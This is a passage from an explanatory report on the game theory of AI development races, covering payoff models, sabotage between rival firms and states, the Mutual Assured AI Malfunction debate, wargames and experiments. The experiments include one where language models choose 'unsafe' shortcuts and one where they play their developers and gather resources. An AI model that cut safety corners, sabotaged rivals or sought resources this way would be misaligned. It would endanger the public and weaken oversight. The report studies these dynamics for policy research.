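| *p* = 10%, *q* = 20% | 90 | 18 | 48 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| *p* = 40%, *q* = 60% | 60 | 12 | 24 | Stag hunt |
| *p* = 40%, *q* = 90% | 60 | 12 | 6 | Restraint is dominant |

If Birch holds back, Alder gains by racing only when *p* is below 30%. If Birch races, Alder gains by joining in only when 60(1 − *q*) is more than 20(1 − *p*). When *p* is 40%, *q* must be below 80%. Two people can therefore agree on what winning, losing and cooperating are worth and still disagree about which game they describe, because one puts the chance that a lone racer causes a catastrophe at 10% and the other puts it at 40%.

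Restraint becomes dominant when a second racer adds a lot of danger, which the RAND model rules out by assumption. The philosopher accepts that this can happen if the loser's AI could also cause doom. A low *p* combined with a high *q* gives another game, which game theorists call chicken. With *p* at 10% and *q* at 80%, Alder would like to race alone and get 90, but if Birch is racing, it would rather hold back and get 18 than join in and get 12. Each company would then like to convince the other that it is sure to race.

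Whether a company should race also depends on whom a catastrophe would ruin. If *p* is 40% and *q* is 70%, two racing companies get 18 each. If Birch races and its catastrophe would ruin both companies, Alder gets only 12 by holding back, so it should race. If a catastrophe would ruin only companies that had raced, Alder would keep its 20 by holding back, so it should not race. A shared catastrophe therefore removes much of the protection that restraint gives against a reckless rival. The danger can still deter a company whose rival is cautious, unlike in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, where a shared catastrophe deters nobody.

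Alder and Birch act on what they believe about *p* and *q*, and they may disagree. Suppose Alder believes *p* is 40% and *q* is 60%, while Birch believes they are 10% and 20%. Birch will race whatever Alder does. If Alder knows this, it will race too, because it expects 24 from racing and 12 from holding back. Evidence that the danger is greater than Birch thinks might change Birch's choice, but a promise from Alder would not.

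Unequal strength can also prevent cooperation. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that either pause to make their AI safe or race with a 15% risk that the winner's AI causes a catastrophe. In one case, the states are equally strong, the winner takes everything, and small differences in strength matter a lot. By the paper's formulas, both states will then race if a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt, and above that both pause.

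If a catastrophe is twice as bad as victory is good, equally strong states are in a stag hunt. But if one state leads by 0.2, on a scale where racing adds 0.15 to a state's strength, the leader pauses and the laggard races, regardless of what the other does. Roussel and colleagues believe a stable moratorium is becoming more plausible, citing open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. These are signs of concern, but they don't show how a government would weigh a catastrophe against losing to a rival.

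### What makes restraint easier

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) identifies five factors that help companies cooperate on safety. One is trust that the others will cooperate. The other four are the payoffs for each combination of choices. In the stag hunt with *p* at 40% and *q* at 60%, Alder does best to hold back if it is more than 55% sure that Birch will. The table shows how changing each payoff by six points lowers the 55% threshold.

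| Factor | Change in payoff | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shared upside | Joint restraint pays 76 instead of 70 | 43% |
| Low exposure | Holding back alone pays 18 instead of 12 | 38% |
| Low advantage | Racing alone pays 54 instead of 60 | 43% |
| Shared downside | A joint race pays 18 instead of 24 | 38% |

In the prisoner's dilemma with *p* at 10% and *q* at 20%, each company does better by racing even if it is certain the other won't. A fine of 25 for racing would reduce the payoff from 90 to 65 for a lone racer and from 48 to 23 for each of two racers. That would make the game a stag hunt, in which a company does better by not racing if it is just over 50% sure that the other won't race either.

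Customers, courts and regulators impose penalties of this kind in many industries, but Askell and colleagues doubt that the existing penalties are strong enough for AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a model is, much of the harm may fall on other people, and a company can't pay for damage that exceeds its resources. Companies can build trust by being open about their intentions and actions, but distrust also spreads, so some forgiveness is useful. Agreements also need to be clear, because a company may neglect safety without meaning to break an agreement, and its rivals may not be able to tell whether it has broken it.

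### Repeated choices and secrecy

Companies and countries make these choices many times, so they can reward restraint and punish shortcuts. Askell and colleagues note that repetition can make a prisoner's dilemma more like a stag hunt. Abraham and colleagues also analyse a repeated game, in which AGI might arrive in any round.

In the earlier example with a cost of 10, a country gets 60 if both stay at the baseline, 66 if it alone accelerates and 50 if both do. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and the countries earn the same from their existing AI at either pace. They agree to stay at the baseline, and if one breaks the agreement, both accelerate from the next round on. A country that cheats has a 10% chance of getting 66 and a 90% chance of ending up in a race where it gets 50. Its average payoff is 51.6, so it does better to keep the agreement and get 60. But if AGI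 had a 70% chance of arriving in each round, cheating would give it 61.2 on average, and the threat of retaliation would no longer deter it.

Secrecy weakens the threat in the same way. With a 10% chance per round, a country that can accelerate unnoticed for nine rounds gets 59.8 on average, and one that can do so for ten rounds gets 60.4. The agreement therefore holds only if the rival can detect cheating within nine rounds.

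Repeated rounds can also create a dilemma that doesn't exist in any single round. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which two unsafe players earn more in each round than two safe ones. But their risk accumulates, and if it can rise above about 13%, both would do better over the whole race by playing safe.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find that delays in learning about rivals' unreleased models matter only at intermediate levels of risk. At those levels, firms can sustain a safe pace if they learn about each other's models quickly enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could therefore benefit from letting outside evaluators track their internal progress.

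Faster detection doesn't always help, however. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm can't restart once it has stopped, and that each firm suspects its rival may be the kind that never stops. If the suspicion is strong, both race until disaster strikes. If it is moderate, both may stop immediately, but somewhat faster detection can make this outcome unstable, because each firm then loses less by waiting to see its rival stop first. Only much faster detection makes stopping immediately stable again.

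## When does it pay to sabotage a rival?

So far, Alder and Birch have chosen only how fast to go and how careful to be. When the reward depends on finishing first, Alder can also improve its chances by slowing Birch down.

### The economics of sabotage

Economists worked out the basic problem by thinking about employees. If a firm promotes whoever performs best, a worker can get ahead by doing better or by making a colleague do worse. Edward Lazear, who published one of the first models of such behaviour in 1989, defined sabotage as any costly action by which one worker reduces another's output. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015) surveys the research that followed. Its examples include Microsoft employees who withheld information from colleagues under a system that ranked them, and salesmen whom the National Cash Register Company sent in the 1890s to persuade shopkeepers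 to cancel orders from its rivals. The economists' definition therefore covers some acts of obstruction.

In the standard model, a player's expected payoff is the value of losing, plus the probability of winning times the difference in value between winning and losing, minus costs. Suppose winning is worth 100 more to Alder than losing, and sabotaging Birch would raise Alder's chance of winning by ten percentage points. The expected benefit is 10. If the sabotage costs 4 to carry out and brings a 20% chance of a penalty of 50, its expected cost is 14, so Alder would be worse off. If the chance of detection falls to 5%, the expected cost falls to 6.5 and sabotage becomes worthwhile. It is also worthwhile with a 20% chance of detection if winning is worth 200 more than losing, because the expected benefit is then 20.

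Laboratory experiments confirm that a larger gap between prizes leads to more sabotage, but most evidence from real contests comes from sport, where referees record the offences. Spanish football teams committed more fouls after the league raised the reward for a win from two points to three. Judo offences increased after new rules in 2009 allowed each player one offence without a penalty. Nobody keeps such records for companies, and a foul in front of a referee is minor compared with wrecking a rival's research.

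The number of rivals matters because a saboteur takes all the risk but shares the benefit with any remaining rivals. If two equal companies are racing and one knocks the other out, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 100%. If there are five, it rises only from 20% to 25%, and the other three gain just as much without taking any risk. An American developer that damaged one of its two closest competitors would also help the other. The United States and China have fewer other rivals who would benefit, so this restraint is weaker between them.

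When there are several rivals, the strongest is usually the target. In experiments with three players, those who led before the final round suffered the most sabotage, and players who expected this held back early on to avoid taking the lead. Chowdhury and Gürtler suggest hiding the standings from the players. AI companies can't hide the scores of models they have released, but they can keep a stronger model private, and fear of sabotage is one more reason to do so. Studies of horse racing and football also suggest that sabotage is more common between closely matched rivals, so a close race, which tempts developers to cut corners on safety, may also tempt them to sabotage each other.

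To reduce sabotage, Lazear proposed narrowing the gap between the winner's and loser's prizes and keeping rivals physically apart. Nobody sets the prize in the AI race, but governments can raise the penalties for sabotage. Rivals can also deter each other by threatening to retaliate, if they can find out who attacked them. In one experiment, however, destruction escalated when players could retaliate against retaliation.

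### Sabotage in the race to be first

In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, when everyone's capability is public, the leading team's safety can be no higher than its lead divided by enmity. The model doesn't include sabotage, so the table shows an unpublished extension in which sabotage changes the lead and sometimes the enmity.

| | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
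| Before any sabotage | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Leader sets the laggard back | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Laggard narrows the gap | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| Laggard takes the lead | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| Before any sabotage, milder rivals | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Leader sets the laggard back and angers it | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |

Suppose Alder leads by 0.2 and sets Birch back by another 0.3. Alder can then take more precautions, and the risk of disaster falls from 80% to 50%. Alder also gains, because the leader's expected payoff equals its safety level. If Birch instead damages Alder's project and narrows the gap to 0.1, Alder has to take more risks to stay ahead, and the risk of disaster rises to 90%.

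With an enmity of 1, Birch's payoff is zero as long as Alder stays in front, so Birch gains only if it does enough damage to take the lead. If it then leads by 0.3, the race is safer than before. But if luck also matters, as in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, merely narrowing the gap improves Birch's chances, and it may be tempted to do the kind of damage that makes the race most dangerous.

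Sabotage can also backfire by making the victim angry. In the last two rows, Alder increases its lead from 0.2 to 0.3, but Birch finds out and enmity rises from 0.5 to 1. The risk of disaster rises from 60% to 70%, and Alder's payoff falls from 0.4 to 0.3. In general, a leader's sabotage makes the race safer only if it increases the lead by a larger proportion than it increases enmity. With enmity at 1, Alder would need a lead of 0.4 to bring the risk back to 60%.

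The extension leaves out the cost of sabotage and assumes that both companies know the new gap, which a covert attack might conceal. It also omits the direct damage to safety. A company rushing to repair its systems may skip more tests, and a model that someone has tampered with may be harder to control.

### Why two states might both choose sabotage

Root's June 2026 RAND paper applies similar reasoning to the United States and China. It begins with a one-round prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation would bring both countries the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium.

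Suppose, for example, that two countries each get a payoff of 10 if neither sabotages the other. If only one commits sabotage, it gets 12 and its victim gets 5. If both do, each gets 7. Sabotage adds 2 to a country's payoff whatever the other does, so both choose it, and each ends up 3 points worse off than if neither had.

Root then adds repeated rounds, the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that might follow from a breakthrough. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, repeated rounds could keep both countries at a slower pace through the threat of future retaliation. But repetition can also let an early advantage grow.

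Only Root's last extension gives both countries a possible reason to cooperate, in this case on preventing proliferation. It includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous systems, and AI that pursues the wrong goals. In the example above, if each attack also added to a shared danger that left each country worse off by 3, the attacker would lose more than the 2 it gains from attacking. But sabotage might also lower the shared danger by slowing down a reckless project, and concern about that danger would then favour more sabotage.

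### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) hope to turn the temptation to sabotage rivals into a source of stability. Under their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states respond to any rival's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI with preventive sabotage. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side dares to attack because the other could still destroy it in return.

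IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, presents the argument with the United States in the lead:

1. If the United States alone had superintelligence, it could disempower China.
2. China would sabotage the American project to prevent that.
3. The United States would back down rather than risk a world war.

Hendrycks and his co-authors predict that this stand-off will keep the United States from building superintelligence on its own. They also recommend strengthening it, so that both countries would develop AI slowly and safely under a continuing threat of sabotage. Someone could accept the prediction and still reject the recommendation. A country might sabotage a rival because it fears being dominated, but also because a rival that lost control of its superintelligence would endanger everyone.

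The threats escalate from spying and covert interference to open disruption of AI projects, and then to the use of force and threats to things unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest steps gives the target a chance to stop before the conflict grows.

Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that states keep the stand-off stable by telling each other which projects they would act against and how far they would go. States should also use inspections and other checks to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services, and place large data centres away from cities so that an attack would endanger fewer civilians. They should avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that a rival could no longer stop them.

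Sabotage also has to come in time. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue that a state has to notice a dangerous project and stop it within the rival's "breakout time", the time needed to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. If breakout takes six months, a state that needs four months to notice and one to respond has a month to spare. If AI speeds up the research so that breakout takes only three months, the same state would respond two months too late, and its threat would be useless. States could lengthen the breakout time by giving up some of their computing power, much as the naval powers agreed in 1922 to scrap warships.

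MAIM also requires rivals to show more restraint than they do in Root's first model. A threat can deter a state only if the state will be left alone when it complies. If sabotage is a dominant strategy, a rival will attack anyway, so the state gains nothing by complying.

### Would the threat work?

To carry out its threat at the right moment, a state needs to know what its rival is doing. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that this is harder than MAIM's supporters acknowledge. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm is much harder to see, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A state that misses a breakthrough could lose its independence, so a nervous government may prefer to strike on weak evidence. Its rival may expect this and want to strike first.

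Even good intelligence would often raise false alarms if real bids for dominance were rare. Suppose an agency watches 200 projects, of which ten are dangerous, and judges each correctly 90% of the time. It would flag nine of the dangerous projects and 19 of the harmless ones, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be false.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They believe that inspections and regular talks would reduce the danger, but that states won't accept them without pressure. *Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that this plan is circular. States need inspections to know when a threat is justified, but they are supposed to get those inspections by making threats. Hendrycks and Khoja could answer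 that states can start with espionage, but MAIM would then depend on the least reliable information in its early stages.

Critics also ask what would trigger an attack. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while AI improves in small steps, none of which looks serious enough to justify sabotage. The threshold that MAIM's supporters mention most often is "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research done by AI systems with full autonomy. MIRI's essay argues that this is about as late as a state could possibly respond, and that models good at ordinary programming are likely to be good at AI research too.

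Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have a recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They add that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have said they would respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has tested them. But ambiguity may work less well for AI, because a state knows when it is attacking another country's power grid, whereas a developer may not know in advance that its next model will cross the line.

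Wildeford and Delaney warn that China could risk a nuclear response if it sabotaged an American project. Its leaders might therefore decide that carrying out a threat of sabotage was not worth the risk, which would give the United States little reason to believe the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state can show its resolve through a series of small, escalating steps before anyone resorts to force. They also expect governments to come to see a bid for superintelligence as an act of aggression in itself, which would make sabotage easier to defend as self-protection.

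Defenders of MAIM also point out that it doesn't depend on retaliation, so it can work even if nobody can tell who carried out an attack. That holds for the threat to the project, but the risk of war remains, because a victim that can't identify its attacker may blame the wrong country.

The last objection is that sabotage may not stop a determined state, which could move its work underground, spread it over many sites or rebuild what it lost. MIRI's essay concludes that attacks would probably delay a project without ending it, and that a delay is a weak deterrent when the prize is world dominance. A simple calculation supports the second point. Suppose a state gets 10 by holding back, 100 by racing successfully, and −20 if it races and sabotage stops it. Racing is worth it unless the chance of being stopped is above 75%. If racing successfully is worth 1,000, that chance has to be above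 97%.

According to Hendrycks and Khoja, today's largest data centres are too big and produce too much heat to hide easily, and protecting them would take time and money that a state could otherwise spend on getting ahead. They also argue that the threat of sabotage would be useful even if it didn't stop the race, because it could push a rival towards less dangerous methods. If the rival fortified its project and refused inspections, others would at least know what it intended. These replies make a good case that sabotage could slow a project down, but a state that learns its rival's intentions only after the project is secure may have few options left short of war.

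### Mutual restraint as an alternative

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND researcher Mazarr proposes nearly the opposite. He and two colleagues had earlier warned that MAIM could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Under his "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also watch the other closely, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and protect its AI systems and the rest of society against attacks and accidents.

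MAIM would keep AI projects vulnerable so that rivals can stop them, whereas Mazarr wants states to disperse, conceal and defend them so that nobody can expect to gain by striking first. He argues that this is closer to what kept the peace in the Cold War, when both sides had weapons that could survive an attack and be used to retaliate. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend making the AI ecosystem more resilient, rather than trying to win the race or slow it down.

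Mazarr admits that the two governments trust each other too little to rely on promises. His plan assumes that superintelligence will develop gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment will offer one side complete control. If so, the gap between the winner's and the loser's prize would stay small, and sabotage would seldom be worth the risk. Wildeford and Delaney add that a country that fell behind might steal the leading model, and could probably still rely on its nuclear weapons for protection.

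Hendrycks and Khoja think that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming advantage. If they are right, a promise not to interfere would be hardest to keep when it mattered most. Protecting projects from interference would also make it harder for outsiders to stop one that was about to get out of control. MAIM only partly addresses that danger because, as Barnett and Scher point out, two countries that no longer feared each other could still rush to build superintelligence for economic reasons.

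## What do people and AI models do in race games?

In every model so far, players calculate correctly and care only about their payoffs. Real people misjudge risks, copy each other and act out of spite. To see what difference this makes, researchers have put people, and more recently language models, into invented races.

### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which teams race to build advanced AI. Researchers in Oxford and Cambridge tried out a free-form version in 2017 and gave it fixed rules in 2019. Usually two teams play governments, such as the United States and China, and two play technology companies, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. A full game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*.

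Each turn has three steps:

1. Every team secretly chooses up to two policy actions and decides how to divide its AI research. The policy actions are open-ended, so a team can try almost anything, from proposing a treaty to spying on a rival.
2. The facilitator reveals all the choices at once and works out what happens.
3. The results change each team's budget and its "soft", "hard" and "cyber" power, which affect what the team can do in later turns.

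Research in the game follows a technology tree, a chart showing which discoveries and products depend on earlier ones. The tree ends with what the designers call radically transformative AI. When a team deploys it, a roll of the dice decides whether it is safe, and earlier safety work improves the odds. The main shortcut is to put effort into advancing along the tree instead of into safety work.

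*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) collects what the three senior facilitators learned from 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024. The facilitators saw company teams begin to race one another, "emphasizing safety to governments but often deprioritizing it internally" (quoted in Axios). Teams tended to leave safety work until late in the game, and they often spied on each other.

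Government teams that saw themselves falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying its most advanced AI. The designers reported growing concern about this over the years. Supporters of MAIM hope a credible threat would make such attacks unnecessary.

Teams repeatedly reached international agreements, although these often came under strain. Players tended to divide into national blocs. Interruptions to the chip supply slowed AI development but didn't stop it. Gruetzemacher told Axios that the race was very sensitive to changes of power in the United States. He also said that players could still prioritize safety when they treated it as part of national security.

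There are good reasons not to read these patterns as forecasts. The people who designed the game also ran it and wrote the paper. Facilitators decide whether an improvised plan succeeds, so their own views about AI races could have influenced the events they later reported. The findings also rely on the facilitators' memories. An expert interviewer questioned them in a structured way, which helps, but a facilitator's recollection that something happened "often" can't be turned into a percentage.

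Most of the players already worked on AI risk or took a close interest in it. They would have known the standard story of a race in which companies neglect safety, and some may have acted it out. Others may have paid little attention. All the games before 2022 took place online, and Gruetzemacher said that people tend to lose interest or work on emails in that setting.

The rules may also encourage teams to postpone safety work. If an hour of safety work improves the final roll by the same amount whenever a team does it, while early research opens up further branches of the tree, a sensible team will do the research first and risk running out of time for safety. Real developers face something similar, since a developer like Alder can't test a model before training it. But they also release many models, and each release can do harm or teach them something.

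RAND has held exercises with people closer to government. By October 2025 its team had run 52 of them, using nine AGI crises, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders, according to Girven. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, report on ten exercises about an AI-designed virus. The 119 participants included senior government officials. But the players are all on the same side. For example, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, asked players to act as a committee of the US National Security Council and recommend a response to a "robot insurgency". Such exercises can show how officials handle a crisis, but not whether they would cut corners to beat a rival team.

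### Two people, one prize

A laboratory experiment is much less realistic, but it lets researchers count what players do. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online and paired them at random. Each person played a company in a technology race. The game is a version of the race that Han and colleagues modelled in 2019.

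In every round, both players chose "safe" or "unsafe" at the same time. The table shows how many units a player earned in that round and how far the player moved.

| Player's choice | Earnings if rival is safe | Earnings if rival is unsafe | Steps forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 | 1.5 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. It had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one, so its expected length was nine rounds. When it ended, the player who had taken more steps won 100 units, worth £2. If the players tied, they split the prize.

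Each unsafe choice raised a player's risk of a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The risk was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a player who chose unsafe in six out of nine rounds under the 60% cap had a 40% risk. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, so losers kept their earnings from each round, however often they had chosen unsafe.

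The next table shows the average total earnings of players who make the same choice in every round.

| Risk cap | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

If these were the only two strategies, the 60% and 90% caps would create a stag hunt. Under the 10% cap, unsafe play is dominant, and two unsafe players earn slightly more than two safe ones. The race would be a prisoner's dilemma only if the cap were between the 13% mentioned earlier and about 51%, a range the experiment didn't cover.

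Players could also mix safe and unsafe choices, which makes restraint harder to sustain. A player who chooses unsafe just once beats an always-safe rival by half a step. In a nine-round race under the 90% cap, that choice carries a 10% risk of a setback but raises average earnings to 99 units, compared with 59 for a tie. One unsafe choice can therefore be very profitable even when reckless play is not.

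A player can also earn more by losing the race than by winning it. Suppose that, under the 90% cap, one player is always unsafe while the other starts safe and then copies its rival. After nine rounds, the copier is half a step behind and has earned 16.6 units. The winner gets the prize but will probably lose it to a setback, so it earns 11.8 units on average.

### What the players did

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play safe more often under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap. They also expected a player's general attitude to risk, which they measured with a choice of six gambles, to predict unsafe play.

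Both predictions were wrong. Players chose the unsafe option about 56% of the time under either cap, and their choice of gamble barely predicted how they raced.

After seeing these results, the researchers added the group with the 10% cap, whose members chose unsafe 64% of the time, a modest but statistically significant difference from the other two groups. (One caption in the paper reverses the direction of this difference.) The lower risk may not explain all of the difference, because the researchers recruited the groups at different times. In the analysed sample, 69% of the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. Nationality didn't significantly predict unsafe play, but the groups may have differed in other ways.

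People reacted much less to risk than theory predicted. Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model of the game, in which players tend to adopt strategies that earn more. At its main setting, the model predicts 99% unsafe play under the 10% cap, 98% under the 60% cap and 2% under the 90% cap. They could bring these predictions closer to the real results only by adding a lot of random behaviour.

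The more interesting findings come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after their predictions had failed. These analyses cover 2,888 decisions that 338 people in 172 pairs made from the second round onwards. The results need more caution because researchers who try several analyses are more likely to find a pattern by chance.

The clearest pattern was that players copied their rivals. A player who had just played safe was more likely to switch to unsafe if the rival had just played unsafe. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high (coefficient 0.607), which raises the chance of playing unsafe from 50% to 65% for a player otherwise equally likely to choose either option. Players who had chosen unsafe in the first round were also somewhat more likely to do so later, but this result was only marginally significant.

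Copying looks weaker in the analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. The coefficient falls to 0.282 and narrowly misses significance at the usual 5% level (*p* = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs. But people often copy their opponent's last move in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments, so it would be surprising if nobody did so here.

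The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe, each step of lead had a coefficient of −0.296 for choosing unsafe. By that estimate, a player with a 50% chance of choosing unsafe when level would have a 57% chance when one step behind. The *p*-value was 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold, and the effect was no longer significant when the analysis excluded players' first-round choices.

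The pattern also depends on the player's last move. For players who had just played unsafe against a safe rival, the coefficients add up to +0.17 per step, so being ahead went with slightly *more* unsafe play. Overall, winners chose unsafe more often than losers, partly because unsafe choices put a player in front. This makes it hard to separate the effect of being ahead from the behaviour that got the player there.

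Even if falling behind does make people less cautious, the rules offer a simple explanation. A player who is sure to lose cannot suffer a setback and earns more from every unsafe round, so they have no reason to play safe. But a real company in second place can still cause an accident that ruins it.

The experiment also can't show that competition causes unsafe play, because everyone had a rival. To test that, the researchers would need a similar group developing the same technology alone. The experiment leaves out harm to other people, too. The word "unsafe" on the screen meant a risk to the player's own bonus, so kind and selfish players had the same reasons to avoid it.

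### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), published a month later, reports the results of the same game with language models as players. Fernández Domingos and Han were among the co-authors. In each round, the model received a description of the race so far and had to pick one of the two choices. A separate program kept score.

Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano 54% and Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83%. Several of the seven models are small, cheap versions, and developers have since released stronger ones.

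An average can hide very different ways of playing. For example, Claude Opus 5 chose unsafe nearly every time under the 10% cap and almost never under the 90% cap. The table gives rates for the five other models, along with the human rates from the second round onwards.

| Player | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
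| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

These rates come from only ten races for each model at each cap, but some of the differences are too large to be noise. The Gemini models became more cautious as the risk rose, whereas GPT-5-nano was cautious at every level of risk.

People also varied much more than any one model. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of moves and found eleven common patterns, and the human players showed all eleven. Every race by Claude Opus 5 followed one of two patterns, in which both players started with safe choices. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but 52% of its races fitted none of the patterns. Matching the average therefore doesn't make a model a good substitute for a group of people.

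Models also differed in what came before an unsafe choice. The researchers trained a program to predict each population's next move from five facts about the race. The rival's last move carried 48% of the weight for people, 51% for Claude Sonnet 5 and only 4% for GPT-5-nano, whose choices depended more on the gap between the players.

One sentence in the prompt could change a model's play almost completely. Pham and colleagues described the company's executive at six levels, from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Going from the lowest level to the highest raised unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. By contrast, people's own attitude to risk had almost no connection with how they played, though the comparison isn't quite fair because nobody told them how bold to be. Still, a researcher who asks a model to imitate a daring chief executive may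 learn mainly how the model interprets the word "daring".

Pham and colleagues also tried races with more competitors. In the earlier theoretical models, extra rivals can put more pressure on safety. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. These results neither confirm nor refute the theory, because adding players also changed the payoffs and the prompt length.

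### Did the models understand the game?

A model can give a valid answer in every round even if it cannot identify who is ahead. Pham and colleagues therefore tested a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 685 questions about the race.

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Recall a rule | 97.4% |
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100.0% |
| Score a finished race | 53.3% |
| Reconstruct the current state of the race | 37.0% |
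| Update the state after a new round | 22.2% |
| Calculate an average payoff | 16.7% |

The model knew the rules but usually couldn't apply them to a race in progress. If a player like this chose the unsafe option when it was behind, that wouldn't show that it feared losing, because it may not have known it was behind.

Small changes in presentation also affected the model's choices. When the researchers gave it a card showing the immediate consequences of each option, unsafe play rose from 52% to 61% under the same rules, though the margins of error overlapped. In another test, they replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q and told the model different stories about the race. Some of the stories changed its behaviour when P meant safe, but none did when Q meant safe, even though the choice of letter should not matter to a player who understands the game.

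These failures don't show that the other models were equally confused. Qwen is not one of the seven models in the main comparison, and larger models may keep track of the race much better. But Pham and colleagues report the full audit only for Qwen, so a reader can't tell whether GPT-5-nano was cautious as a strategy or just tended to pick the option with the reassuring name.

### Models playing their own developers

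In a small exploratory project from May 2026, Claude, GPT, Gemini and a DeepSeek model each played the company that had made it. Each turn represented a year, in which a company could take up to two actions, such as buying computing power, lobbying its government or reducing a competitor's influence. Panels of one Claude, one GPT and one Gemini model checked the moves and scored the results, so three of the four companies had their own models among the judges.

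The project's creators ran dozens of games, each only three turns long. The companies cooperated more when they exchanged more messages. A breakthrough in AI safety research made them more open, while a partial government takeover of computing power led them to gather resources for themselves. However, the scoring rules had a large effect, as the models acquired more resources when the creators gave resources more weight and showed more restraint when good conduct counted for more.

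The list of actions had no option to skip safety tests, and the models always reported their actions to each other truthfully. The project therefore can't show whether a company would take a shortcut or hide one. Being trained by Anthropic also doesn't give Claude special knowledge of what the company's executives would do. For now, the simulation is a way to try out rules for future experiments rather than evidence about the four companies.

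### From players to executives and officials

A chief executive who considers skipping a test has far more at stake than a £2 prize. An accident could kill people or destroy the company, but losing the race could cost it billions. These larger stakes might make an executive more or less careful than the players in the experiment. The experiment offered every player the same prize, so it can't show which is more likely.

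Real decisions also involve many people. Safety staff can object, lawyers can ask for a delay, and a board can overrule the chief executive. In the experiment, each person decided alone and had two minutes per round. Few players of Intelligence Rising have run a company or a government, but they play in teams that argue among themselves, so they imitate one better than the experiment's participants did.

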